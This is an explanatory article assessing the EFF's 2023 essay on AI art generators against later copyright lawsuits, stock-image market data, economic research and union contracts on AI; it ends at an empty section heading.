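# The EFF's 2023 essay "AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market"

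## What the essay argued and the lawsuits it answered

*AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market* is an essay about image generators, programs that train on many captioned images and then produce pictures from text requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published it in April 2023. Its authors were Katharine Trendacosta, who worked on policy and activism at EFF, and Cory Doctorow, a novelist and journalist who was a special adviser to the group. They asked what would happen if the law required the copyright holder's consent to train a model on a copyrighted work, as many artists wanted. They expected this requirement to benefit the large firms that buy and license pictures and to hurt working artists.

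Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, prompted the essay. Its training data came from an index of more than five billion image links, each paired with text, that the nonprofit LAION had built by scraping the public web. Most of the people who had made those images probably knew nothing about it. In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other visual artists filed a class action in California against Stability AI and other companies with image generators. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Delaware on 3 February and brought a parallel case in London. Getty licenses stock images, most of them made by outside photographers and illustrators, and pays these contributors a share of the fees. According to Knowing Machines' *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a summary of the American complaint, Getty alleged that Stability AI had used more than 12 million of its photographs.

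Training is the process in which a program analyses a large set of examples and adjusts its internal numbers to fit them. An image generator trains on pictures with text attached and learns which arrangements of pixels tend to go with which words. When a user later types "dog", it produces pixels associated with that word. A model trained on captions people wrote for the purpose will match requests better than one trained on whatever text sat near a picture on a web page. A program can also learn accidental patterns in its data. Trendacosta and Doctorow gave the example of a cancer classifier that treated a ruler in the picture as a sign of a tumour, because radiologists had measured the tumours, while the pictures of benign growths came from a different set and had no rulers.

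### The legal case for free training

The two authors left the legal analysis to a colleague, Kit Walsh. In *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, a companion post that EFF published on 3 April, Walsh (2023) argued that training AI art generators is probably fair use. Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Courts judge it case by case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user takes, and the harm to the market for the original.

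Walsh took the process in stages. Downloading pictures in order to analyse them resembles what a search engine does, and a step that somebody has to take on the way to a lawful use is often lawful itself. Then comes the storing of what the analysis yields. The artists' complaint described Stable Diffusion as a compressed store of its training images, and Walsh answered with arithmetic. The model takes up four gigabytes and the training set held more than five billion images, so the average share of each image is at most

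4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000,000,000 images = 0.8 bytes,

or about six bits. Even a tiny image file runs to thousands of bytes.

This average means that a model can't store all five billion pictures. Walsh acknowledged that it could still store some, since it can devote far more than a byte to a picture that appeared hundreds of times during training. Privacy research had estimated the chance of extracting a given training image at less than one in a million, even with a prompt designed to retrieve it, and the risk fell on images that appeared many times in the training set. By that estimate, a handful of copyright holders might have a claim, but neither complaint showed that its plaintiffs were among them.

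The artists also argued that the model itself is a derivative work of everything in its training set. Walsh replied that a derivative work must be substantially similar to its original, and that copyright does not cover the common motifs of a genre or facts, such as that cats have four legs. Walsh also thought the theory was dangerous for artists, because if taking any element of another person's picture were infringement, an illustrator could be sued for copying the way a favourite artist draws eyes.

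Walsh gave much less attention to market harm, which troubled artists most. Walsh listed it among the four fair use factors but argued almost entirely from the purpose of the copying and the small amount the model retains. A judge who gave more weight to competition from generated pictures could accept all of Walsh's arithmetic and still rule against fair use.

American courts had still not settled the matter on 5 November 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. By then the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled against Ross, a defunct start-up, finding that fair use did not cover training its AI legal research tool on another company's editorial material, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...* But the judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd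 Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported, and copyright lawyers expect litigants to test almost immediately how far the reasoning extends.

### The argument against a permission requirement

Trendacosta and Doctorow set fair use aside and supposed, for the sake of argument, that the law did require permission. They argued that a small number of companies commission millions of works a year and can set the terms of a deal because the other side has few alternatives. Their main example was Getty, which they called a monopoly in stock and event photography. A newspaper that wanted to do without Getty would have to send its own photographer to every red carpet, or find out which freelancers had been there and license photos from them one by one.

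Requiring permission to train on a work would create a training right, the legal power to allow or refuse that training. The holder could sell this right or sign it away, and the big firms would amend their standard contracts to make anyone who wanted to work for them hand it over. Trendacosta and Doctorow said that game companies were already doing this, requiring voice actors to begin each session by recording a waiver of any right to control whether a model could be trained on their voices.

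The waivers are the best evidence in the essay because they are an existing practice rather than a prediction. They also have an implication that the essay does not discuss. The companies, which the essay does not name, were asking for these waivers when no general permission requirement was in force. It seems that a firm with enough bargaining power will ask a worker to give up any control that might exist, just in case. That makes it very believable that Getty or a comics publisher would do the same under a permission requirement, and fairly likely that they would do it without one.

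Once a firm holds the training rights to its own catalogue, it can train a model and stop paying the people whose work fills it. Trendacosta and Doctorow wrote that fees to creative workers were Getty's largest expense, which would give it a strong reason to build a good replacement for them. (Getty later released its own image generator.) They expected the same of the two companies that make nearly all American comic books and the one that controls most role-playing games.

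Everybody else would be shut out. Volunteers who release an open-source model cannot get a licence from everyone with rights in five billion images, which a company that has been collecting copyright assignments from its workers does not need to do. So someone running a weekly role-playing game could no longer use a generator to illustrate an important scene, and a child could not make a comic from text prompts, though neither would have hired an illustrator.

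The EFF feared that if only a few cautious companies could train a model, pictures would become more uniform and more sanitised. Commercial generators were already refusing requests that might lead to nude images, and "AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market" argued that such rules fall hardest on queer people and others whose identities get labelled "adult". Freely available models offered a way around these rules because anyone can alter them. Some of the uniformity would remain whoever owned the model, since, as the essay noted, generators tend toward the average of their training data and many produce white people by default. An open model starts out with the same bias, but people outside the company can try to correct it.

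Trendacosta and Doctorow conceded that a permission requirement would help artists in the short term, because generators would disappear or get worse and would put less pressure on wages. They thought the relief would last only until the big firms had rewritten their contracts and built their own models. They did not say how long that would take, though the difference between two years and fifteen would matter greatly to a mid-career illustrator.

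### What a training right is worth to an artist

The bargaining step is easier to check with invented figures. Suppose a commission is worth $1,000 to a firm and the artist's next best offer is $400. The right to train on the finished picture is worth another $100 to the firm, and nobody else wants to buy that right.

If the firm sets the terms, it pays the artist $400, just enough to keep them from walking away. Adding the training right to the contract raises the firm's gain from $600 to $700, but the artist still gets $400. If the two sides instead split the gain equally, the artist gets $700 when there is no training right to sell ($400 plus half of $600) and $750 when the contract includes it ($400 plus half of $700).

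So the right brings the artist between nothing and $50, depending on bargaining power, and Trendacosta and Doctorow in effect assumed that in creative labour markets it brings close to nothing. They did not consider whether the right has other buyers, which may matter just as much. If an AI company would pay the artist $60 for it, the artist's fallback rises to $460, and even a firm that dictates its terms has to match that.

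The example covers a single commission, but artists mainly feared losing future commissions to a model. That could happen with or without a permission requirement, since a model that Getty trains on pictures it has under contract can replace an illustrator just as well as one that Stability AI trains on scraped pictures. Without the requirement, nobody has to pay the illustrator even the $50. Trendacosta and Doctorow accepted that generators could replace some of what artists sell, as software had replaced some human transcribers.

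To show that artists would do worse under a permission requirement than under free training, the essay needed to identify a harm that only the requirement produces. If only one firm had a good model, it might drive an even harder bargain with the artists it still hires. Artists would also lose cheap tools that can save them time, for instance on a rough first draft or on shading a flat image, and perhaps a way to compete with the big firms. These harms must be weighed against the temporary relief that the essay conceded, whatever the training right fetches, and the small private commissions that free generators take away. The essay held that for every image that displaces a cheap commission, countless others displace nobody's living. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the people who lived on those commissions.

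"AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market" supports a narrower conclusion much better, that a permission requirement would concentrate control over image generators in the firms that already own large catalogues. That conclusion requires only that licensing billions of images is expensive and that a standard contract is easy to change. The essay does not establish that artists would end up poorer under a permission requirement than under free training. It also does not address artists who object to training without consent regardless of its effect on fees. The essay favors something like the contract terms that the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, was then seeking.

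### The Getty watermark

Getty's complaint showed one of its photographs beside a Stable Diffusion picture with a garbled Getty watermark, which Getty took as proof that the output contained its material. Trendacosta and Doctorow argued that the model drew the watermark because it had learned that pictures of celebrities on red carpets usually have one, much as the cancer classifier had learned to connect rulers with tumours. They saw the watermark as evidence of Getty's hold on celebrity photography.

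This account of the mechanism is plausible. In her 2026 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Getty's own complaint appeared to treat the watermarks as "incidental byproducts" of overfitting or memorization, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it reproduces their quirks. She was describing Getty's allegations and made no finding about how the model works.

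The explanation weakens Getty's case less than the essay suggested. A model can learn to connect red carpets with a Getty watermark only if its training set contained many watermarked Getty pictures, which was Getty's complaint. The inference about monopoly is also weak. A newspaper that has paid for a photograph normally prints it without the watermark, and the marked copies are mostly previews. The number of watermarks in a scraped data set therefore probably reflects how many previews the scraper picked up at least as much as Getty's share of news photography. In trade mark law, the question is whether the public might be confused about where a picture comes from, regardless of how the mark got there.

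### What became of the lawsuits

Getty partly succeeded on this last point in the High Court in London. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that some early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed Getty's trade marks. The finding was narrow, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. On likelihood of confusion, it covered the mark of Getty's subsidiary iStock in outputs of the version 1 models, and the Getty Images marks in outputs of version 2.1. The claim failed for the later SD XL and version 1.6 because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had actually generated a watermarked picture with them. One of the examples that counted was known at trial as the "Spaceships Image", so the watermarks were not limited to red-carpet pictures. The judge rejected Stability AI's argument that its users were responsible for any infringement (SiliconANGLE,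 2025). *A win for AI developers?* (Stait, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) still called the result a pyrrhic victory for Getty.

According to Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its copyright claim about training during the trial because it had too little evidence that any of the training had taken place in the UK. It also withdrew its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. That left a claim of secondary infringement. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stability AI had imported an infringing article, the model, because making it in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. Smith rejected this argument on the grounds that a model that neither stores nor reproduces the pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Walsh had made a similar argument from the byte count, though under a different country's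 law.

The judgment also touched on contracts, a major concern for Trendacosta and Doctorow. Barry Sookman's *Trademark infringement and AI* (2025) notes the court's view that a click on online terms can meet the signature requirement for an exclusive licence. If the same applies to a training right, a contributor could sign it away during an ordinary upload. Getty has since asked the Court of Appeal to hold Stability AI liable for copyright infringement, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026. The appeal leaves open whether training in the UK without permission would be lawful, because Getty dropped the training claim at trial.

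In the United States, Getty dropped its Delaware suit on 14 August 2025 and refiled the same day in the Northern District of California, where Stability AI accepted the court's jurisdiction. On 23 April 2026, Judge Thompson let six of the seven claims proceed. She dismissed the claim that Stability AI had supplied false copyright information in the form of watermarks, because Getty had not alleged that the company meant to conceal infringement, and gave Getty two weeks to amend it. She did not have to consider fair use, because Stability AI had not asked her to dismiss the copyright claim itself. *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists a hearing on dispositive motions on 13 July 2027 and a jury trial starting on 18 January 2028. Getty filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according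 to Dina's *Getty Images files for bankruptcy, pushes ahead with plan to go private* (2026).

The artists' case has been slower still. Judge William Orrick dismissed many of the claims in 2023, and the artists filed an amended complaint that November. According to Akin Gump's *Amended Complaints Filed in Copyright Cases* (2023), they had to specify the works involved and say more about how similar the outputs were. Orrick let part of the new complaint proceed in August 2024. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes him as writing that the nature of the infringement claim "depends on how Stable Diffusion works". How it works is a matter for experts and evidence. The remaining copyright claims are against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment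 hearing* (2026), Orrick will hear argument on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can sue as a class and whether either side should win without a trial. He has not set a trial date, so neither American case is likely to produce a ruling on fair use before the second half of 2027, more than four years after Trendacosta and Doctorow warned what would follow if the plaintiffs won.

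## What has happened in the image market since 2023

The United States still has no general permission requirement in force, so the essay's main prediction remains untested. But several steps in its argument concern what firms do with contracts and catalogues, and there is now more than three years of evidence on that.

### Training rights by contract

Trendacosta and Doctorow expected large firms to get training rights from artists through standard contracts. Adobe, which the essay does not mention, had just done this without changing its contract. In March 2023 it released Firefly, an image generator trained largely on its stock-image collection, Adobe Stock, under licences that contributors had already signed. Contributors therefore had no chance to refuse, which a new contract would have given them. Some complained that they had agreed to sell pictures through Adobe, not to train a competitor.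 That September Adobe paid contributors a bonus, having decided the amount itself after the training was done.

Getty followed with its own image generator in the autumn of 2023, some months after it sued Stability AI. According to Getty Images' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2024, the company worked with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained the generator only on Getty's creative pictures, the staged and illustrative images that advertisers buy. A version for iStock came out in early 2024. In a later post, the EFF cited the lawsuit and the generator that followed as an example of an established firm using copyright against a rival. Getty's conduct was what the essay had predicted, and it was also consistent with the lawsuit, since Getty objected to training without permission and believed it had permission for its own catalogue.

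Most Getty contributors keep the copyright in their work but sign contracts that let Getty distribute and price it worldwide, often exclusively. Getty also licenses pictures and their captions to other companies developing AI. So a photographer can own a picture and still have little practical control over who trains AI on it.

These deals show that a training right has buyers other than the firm that commissions the work, a question the essay left open. But an AI company that wants millions of captioned pictures has little reason to negotiate with one illustrator when it can license them from Getty or Shutterstock. This demand therefore mostly strengthens the stock-image firms and hardly changes the artist's own fallback options. EFF made a similar point about music. Google reportedly paid more than $400 million to a single record label, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 percent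 of its shares, but little of this reached musicians.

The stock-image firms share some of the money. Getty says it pays contributors on a recurring basis for the use of their work in training, and Shutterstock pays them through a Contributor Fund. Figures for individual payments are hard to find, but according to Getty's accounts, it paid nearly $220 million in royalties of all kinds in 2024 to more than 583,000 contributors and partner companies, or about $377 each. The typical photographer probably got much less, because the partners include large news agencies and broadcasters.

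The part that came from selling data must have been far smaller. Getty puts data licensing in a category with music, prints and some other services, and Getty Images (2026) reported $40.5 million for the whole category in 2024. If all of that had been for training data, and Getty had passed on every dollar, the average contributor would have received about $70. (Getty counts sales from its own generator elsewhere, so contributors may have earned something from those as well.)

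Stock-image firms also have a head start in building generators. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the work into eight stages, from the original creative works through data sets and training to the service that the public uses. Getty already had the pictures, the captions and a website with customers, and it found a partner for the model. This supports the essay's claim that a permission requirement would favour firms with large catalogues.

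### Whether payment for training protects sales

On Adobe Stock and Shutterstock, a customer can buy a contributor's picture or use a generator trained on contributors' pictures. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, built a mathematical model of such a platform to study what happens when the platform must pay for training data. The paper is theoretical and uses no sales data.

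The model has two creators, one with better pictures than the other. Customers' tastes lie evenly along a line from 0, the weaker creator's style, to 1, the stronger creator's style. A customer at point x gets the following net value from each option:

- a picture by the weaker creator: q_L − P − x
- a picture by the stronger creator: q_H − P − (1 − x)
- a generated picture: q_AI − P_AI

Here each q is the quality of a picture, P is the single price that the platform sets for both creators' work, and P_AI is its price for a generated picture. Distance from a buyer's taste doesn't reduce the value of a generated picture, because a generator trained on both creators' work can match any taste exactly. The quality of its pictures is the average of the two creators' qualities plus the quality it had reached before training on their work. Each creator bears a cost for staying on the platform, and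 a creator who leaves takes their work out of the training data.

Luo and colleagues compare two sets of rules. Under the first, creators must allow training if they want to sell on the platform, and they earn only a share of their own sales. Under the second, they can refuse training and still sell, and those who allow it also split a share of the generator's revenue equally.

Without payment for training, the weaker creator earns money only from her sales. If they fall too far, she leaves and the generator gets worse, so the platform keeps human-made pictures cheap enough that her sales just cover her costs. Once the platform pays for training, her share of the generator's revenue covers those costs, and the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of human-made pictures, and customers move to the generator even though it is no better or cheaper than before.

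The paper illustrates this with qualities of 0.7 and 0.4 and a creators' share of 30 percent. Scaled to 1,000 customers, with one unit of quality worth $100, its formulas give these results:

| | Before the generator | Generator, no payment for training | Generator, payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of a generated picture | – | $55.00 | $55.00 |
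| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Generated pictures sold | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |

(The incomes are before the cost of staying on the platform, which is $516 for the weaker creator.)

When creators are paid for training data, the generator takes in $50,875 and each creator gets 15 percent of it, or $7,631. For the weaker creator, that is almost fifteen times what she earned from sales when training was free. The stronger creator also loses most of her sales, but the payment more than makes up for it. Customers are worse off because human-made pictures cost more. In this example the platform also earns less, so it would pay creators only if the law required it. If the generator improves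 enough, it takes the whole market, and both creators earn money only from payments for their data.

This result supports Trendacosta and Doctorow's view on displacement, since paying artists for training doesn't protect their sales and may reduce them further. It counts against Trendacosta and Doctorow's view on income, because both creators end up with more money.

However, the income result depends heavily on the assumption that creators get the same 30 percent share of the generator's revenue as they get from their own sales. The essay argued that a powerful firm would set that share itself. At the prices in the last column, the weaker creator would stay for $516, which is about 1 percent of the generator's revenue. Luo and colleagues leave to future research the case where the platform chooses a separate share. Until then, the model shows how much artists could gain from payment on good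 terms, but not whether they would get those terms.

A second assumption is that creators can withdraw their data. The paper acknowledges that a platform with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect creators' sales. The contracts the essay warned about could grant such rights, and an artist who had signed one might lose both sales and the leverage to demand payment.

Other assumptions affect who gains and by how much. One is that the platform's generator cannot earn anything without contributors' data. Another, in the main version, is that writing a prompt takes no effort. If it takes enough effort, the weaker creator gets some of her sales back. If payment depends on how much each creator's data improves the generator, a creator whose pictures add very little may not cover her costs.

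The model also does not compare a permission requirement with free scraping. The same platform trains on the same two creators' work under both sets of rules, and other companies' generators appear only as an alternative for the platform's customers. The model is most useful for the part of the essay's argument about a firm that already has a catalogue and is deciding what to pay for it.

Shutterstock's 2025 results look a little like the last column of the table (Shutterstock, 2026). Revenue grew by 6 percent despite "continued challenges in our Content business", because the division that includes data had double-digit growth. This doesn't confirm the model, since content sales could have suffered for many reasons, including competition from other companies' generators.

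### What happened when a marketplace admitted generated pictures

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes a study by Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and H. Tai Lam of the University of California, Los Angeles. They used data from a marketplace with nearly 500 million images and videos, and their sample covered more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers.

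Until December 2022, the platform sold only human-made images. It then began accepting AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but it kept them out of markets that mainly serve editorial customers and banned any that referred to brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare markets with and without AI-generated images, before and after the change.

Markets that allowed AI-generated pictures received 78 percent more images each month than the others, and almost all of the additional images were AI-generated. They had 88 percent more active sellers a month, but the number of artists who did not use AI fell by 23 percent. Total sales rose by 39 percent, while purchases of human-made pictures dropped. The average quality of human-made pictures improved, probably because the weaker artists had left.

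The comparison is good, but it may overstate the loss of artists. All these markets are on the same platform, so an illustrator who leaves one full of generated pictures may start selling in one that excludes them. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because customers bought more pictures overall but fewer human-made ones.

This displacement took place without a general permission requirement and before Getty had its own generator, so artists were already losing sales under the rules the essay preferred. A requirement might have prevented some of these losses, at least for a while. Trendacosta and Doctorow conceded this short-term relief, and the study gives an idea of how much artists could have gained from it.

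The rise in the number of sellers also supports the essay's claim that cheap generators let people compete who otherwise could not have. Some established artists also took up the tools and may be selling more than before. Goldberg and Lam concluded that their results do not justify banning generated pictures, and that the challenge is to give everyone fair access to the technology.

### How dominant Getty was

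Getty's accounts only partly support the essay's claim that fees to creative workers were the company's largest expense. Royalties were nearly $220 million in 2024, about 23% of revenue, while selling, general and administrative expenses were $407.8 million. Those expenses include many different costs, such as salaries and marketing, so royalties could still be the largest single item. Either way, royalties are large enough to give Getty the motive the essay described.

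Getty's accounts show no sign that it has acted on that motive. Its cost of revenue, which is presumably mostly royalties, was 26.9 percent of revenue in 2024 and 26.6 percent in 2025, the second full year after it launched its generator. The prediction that Getty would build a model and then stop paying contributors has so far come true only in its first part.

Getty's attempt to merge with Shutterstock provides evidence on whether Getty was a monopoly. The two companies announced the $3.7 billion deal in January 2025, and the US Department of Justice cleared it without conditions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave its interim view in February 2026. According to Getty's annual results, the CMA did not expect the merger to reduce competition substantially in the global market for creative stock pictures, but thought it might do so in the UK market for editorial pictures,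 which cover news, sport and entertainment.

The essay seems to have been wrong, or at least out of date, about a monopoly in creative pictures. Getty Images names Canva, Adobe, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion among its main competitors in that market. It would also be strange for a regulator to accept a merger of equals between two of the best-known stock-image firms if one of them already had a monopoly.

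Its position in editorial pictures is much stronger. It has more than 75 exclusive editorial partners, and sports bodies such as the NBA, FIFA and the International Olympic Committee grant it special commercial rights and access to their events. The essay's example of a newspaper that needs red-carpet pictures belongs to this part of the business, which generators threaten least because newspapers need photographs of real events.

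The CMA then demanded the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business, and Getty abandoned the merger on 7 July 2026, as Schrader (2026) reports in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*. Getty filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 October and gave the court three reasons. Former holders of its warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, had won more than $200 million in judgments and interest. The merger had collapsed. And Getty owed about $239 million a year in debt payments, more than it paid all its contributors in 2024, on borrowing it had arranged to last only until the merger closed.

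Getty said that the trends affecting iStock and its advertising-agency customers "are manageable and would not alone have necessitated" the filing, and it did not blame AI. A company asking investors for new money has good reason to describe its business as healthy, so the sales figures are worth checking too.

Getty's revenue reached a record $981.3 million in 2025, but about $40 million of that was income that Getty booked early from two large licensing deals. Without it, revenue would have been almost flat. Annual subscribers fell by 11.4 percent, to 278,000. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue fell by 2.5 percent, and interest took up a quarter of revenue. Some subscribers may have left for image generators or for cheaper stock pictures from Canva or Adobe, but the debt and the lawsuits are enough to explain the bankruptcy.

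Getty's troubles make it look less like a secure monopoly that can dictate terms indefinitely. They don't refute what Trendacosta and Doctorow said about a permission requirement, because Getty got into trouble without one. A requirement might have helped Getty by weakening the generators it competes with and raising the value of its catalogue. Getty's troubles also don't show that contributors have gained any bargaining power, since a photographer whose main buyer is short of money may be in a worse position than before.

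Getty told contributors that the bankruptcy would not change their royalty rates or contracts. Under the plan, the Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development would put in up to $533 million and own the company, apart from a stake of up to 10 percent for managers. The plan would wipe out more than $500 million of debt and cancel the existing shares. Law360's *Getty Investors Say Ch. 11 Loan Locks In Insider Takeover* reports that a group of shareholders has asked the judge not to give final approval to a $143 million loan that is part of the arrangement, because they think the loan hands control to insiders. Creditors had until 30 November to vote, and the court will consider the plan on 14 December. If the judge approves it, Getty will stop publishing reports with the US securities regulator, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of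 debt*. Outsiders would then find it much harder to tell whether the company was cutting payments to contributors.

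## The alternative: union contracts and no copyright in machine output

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) bargains with the Hollywood studios on behalf of screenwriters. Its minimum basic agreement sets the lowest pay and the rules on credit for everyone the studios hire under it. A writer can ask for more than the minimum but can't agree to less, a protection that the illustrators in Trendacosta and Doctorow's argument lacked. The agreement was up for renewal in the spring of 2023, and the essay cited the WGA's proposal on AI as an example of how to protect artists without a permission requirement.

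### The Guild's opening proposal

The proposal used two terms from the existing contract. "Literary material" is the writing that earns a writer pay and credit. "Source material" is an earlier work, such as a novel, that a script adapts, and a writer who adapts one generally gets a smaller credit than a writer who starts from nothing. In a public thread, the WGA explained that machine-generated text would count as neither. A studio could show such text to a writer, just as it might point to a Wikipedia article, but the text would not affect credit or ownership of the script. The Guild added that machine output was not eligible for copyright.

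Trendacosta and Doctorow thought this would leave a studio with two options. It could hire a writer, pay at least the Guild's rate and own the script, or it could film a machine-written script and save the fee but have no copyright in the script, so a rival could reuse the plot and the characters. They called this a "major poison pill" because studios guard their rights jealously.

The EFF essay's one reservation is that the Guild misunderstood the technology. It says the Guild thought of AI output as a mosaic of the training data and overstated how often that output infringes copyright. (The Guild's thread used the word "regurgitation" and called plagiarism a feature of the process.) The mistake does little to weaken the proposal, because a rule that a machine draft can't reduce a writer's fee works equally well whether the draft is a patchwork of old scripts or entirely new.

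The Guild also wanted control over training, which the essay does not mention. A status sheet from the WGA (2023), dated 1 May, lists a third demand, that nobody may use material covered by the agreement to train AI. In *My history with AI* (2023), John August, a screenwriter on the negotiating committee, described the worry behind this demand, that a studio could feed Nora Ephron's screenplays into a system and get a "new" script in her voice.

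Such a ban differs from the permission requirement that Trendacosta and Doctorow opposed, because it would bind only the companies that sign the agreement and no single writer could waive it. Copyright would have been of little use to the writers because, as August told the US Copyright Office, they create works for hire under the Guild's agreement and do not own the copyright. A training right in their scripts would therefore belong to the studios from the start, without any change to the standard contract, which makes the essay's argument even stronger for screenwriters than for illustrators.

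### What the writers won in 2023 and 2026

The studios rejected the whole AI proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The writers went on strike for nearly five months. The main result on AI was Article 72 of the new agreement, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces in full.

Article 72 gives an example in which a studio asks Writer A to rewrite a screenplay that a machine produced. A rewrite would normally cost less than a new script, but the agreement does not count the machine's draft as assigned material for purposes of pay. The studio must therefore pay Writer A the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts without assigned material. If Writer B later rewrites A's version, B gets only the rewrite minimum.

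The studio must also tell writers when material comes from a machine, and it can't require them to write with a program such as ChatGPT. Writers may use one if the studio agrees. What they produce with it still counts as literary material, so they lose no pay.

The Guild summarizes the main rule as "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", but the clause itself is a definition, under which machine-generated text is not literary material. Nothing in Article 72 expressly forbids a studio from filming a machine-generated script without hiring a writer. Another part of the 2023 agreement makes this harder for television series by requiring at least three writers in the room for a season of up to six episodes and at least six for a season of 13 or more, unless a single writer writes every episode. For a feature film, the main deterrent may be the lack of copyright in the machine's output.

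Stroud (2023), a copyright lawyer, argued in *AI-created scripts are not ready for prime time (yet)* that this deterrent explains why the studios gave in. In Stroud's view, they "were not giving much away at all", because they couldn't have protected machine-written scripts anyway. A clause in Article 72 supports this, since it lets a studio reject any use of AI that could harm the work's copyright. But when the studios turned the proposal down in May, the Copyright Office had already taken its position, and August reported that they were unwilling to limit their future use of the technology. A federal court endorsed the Office's position during the strike, which may have helped change their minds, but the strike itself probably did more.

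The writers got almost nothing on training. The 2023 agreement only preserves their right to argue that training on their work is unlawful. The next agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Members approved it with 90.38 percent of the vote, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The new agreement keeps the 2023 terms and requires studios to notify the Guild when they license scripts for training. The Guild can then ask for a meeting.

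Under the agreement, published by the WGA (2026), this duty applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trains its own model, or lets a sister company do it, has nothing to report. The meeting is to cover "remuneration, if any", so the writers have neither a veto nor a right to a share. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the change as making licensing "slightly more onerous".

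This record partly supports Trendacosta and Doctorow, since even a strong union found it easier to protect its members' fees than to control training. But the Guild, whose strategy the essay admired, has pursued both, and it wants the courts to reject the essay's position on fair use. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its western branch backed the copyright holder against Ross in November 2025, and in October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI.

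### Consent for voice replicas in games

In 2023, companies were asking voice performers in games for training waivers. These performers have since won their own contract, which runs until October 2028. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, reached the agreement in July 2025, ending a strike of almost a year.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a company that wants to generate new dialogue in a performer's voice now needs consent in a separate document or a specifically signed rider. The document must describe the intended use in reasonable detail, including whether the replica will answer players in real time. The company usually can't get consent for future games when it first hires a performer. It pays per generated line, counting about ten words as a line, and must report how it used the replica within 90 days of the game's release. Performers can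 also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, TRT World reported.

This is a permission rule, and it seems useful. Trendacosta and Doctorow had argued that permission is worth little to a worker who must accept a standard contract, but here the union helped write that contract. The value of a right to refuse therefore seems to depend mostly on who negotiates its terms. This fits their view of bargaining power but makes their case against permission itself less general. The agreement protects only people who work for companies that have signed it.

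### The human authorship rule

The other half of the essay's model depends on copyright law. The US Copyright Office protects only works by human authors. In January 2025, it concluded that AI output can be copyrighted only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) reported that writing a prompt does not meet this standard with the technology now generally available.

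The Office had already applied the rule to a well-known picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Its maker had used a generator and also worked on the image himself. The Office asked him to disclaim the generated parts and denied registration when he refused.

The main court case concerned another picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, listed a system he had built, the "Creativity Machine", as the author and said it had made the picture on its own. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

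The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the appeals ruling in place, but the Court could still take up the question later, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out. Thaler's case was also easy, because he claimed no creative part in the picture. The ruling decides little about an illustrator who spends a week refining prompts and repainting the results, and studios are much more likely to work that way than the way Thaler did.

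In *Formalities*, a blog post of 31 October, Doctorow (2026) defended the rule and said it was probably the first time in 25 years that he had cheered on the Copyright Office. He argued that copyright rewards creativity, regardless of how much work went into it. A phone book that takes ten years to compile gets no protection for its numbers, but a haiku written in ten seconds is protected for the author's life plus 70 years. Media executives, he wrote, see copyright as a reward for investment, so they find it absurd that money spent on generating a picture earns them no copyright.

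### How a studio can avoid the penalty

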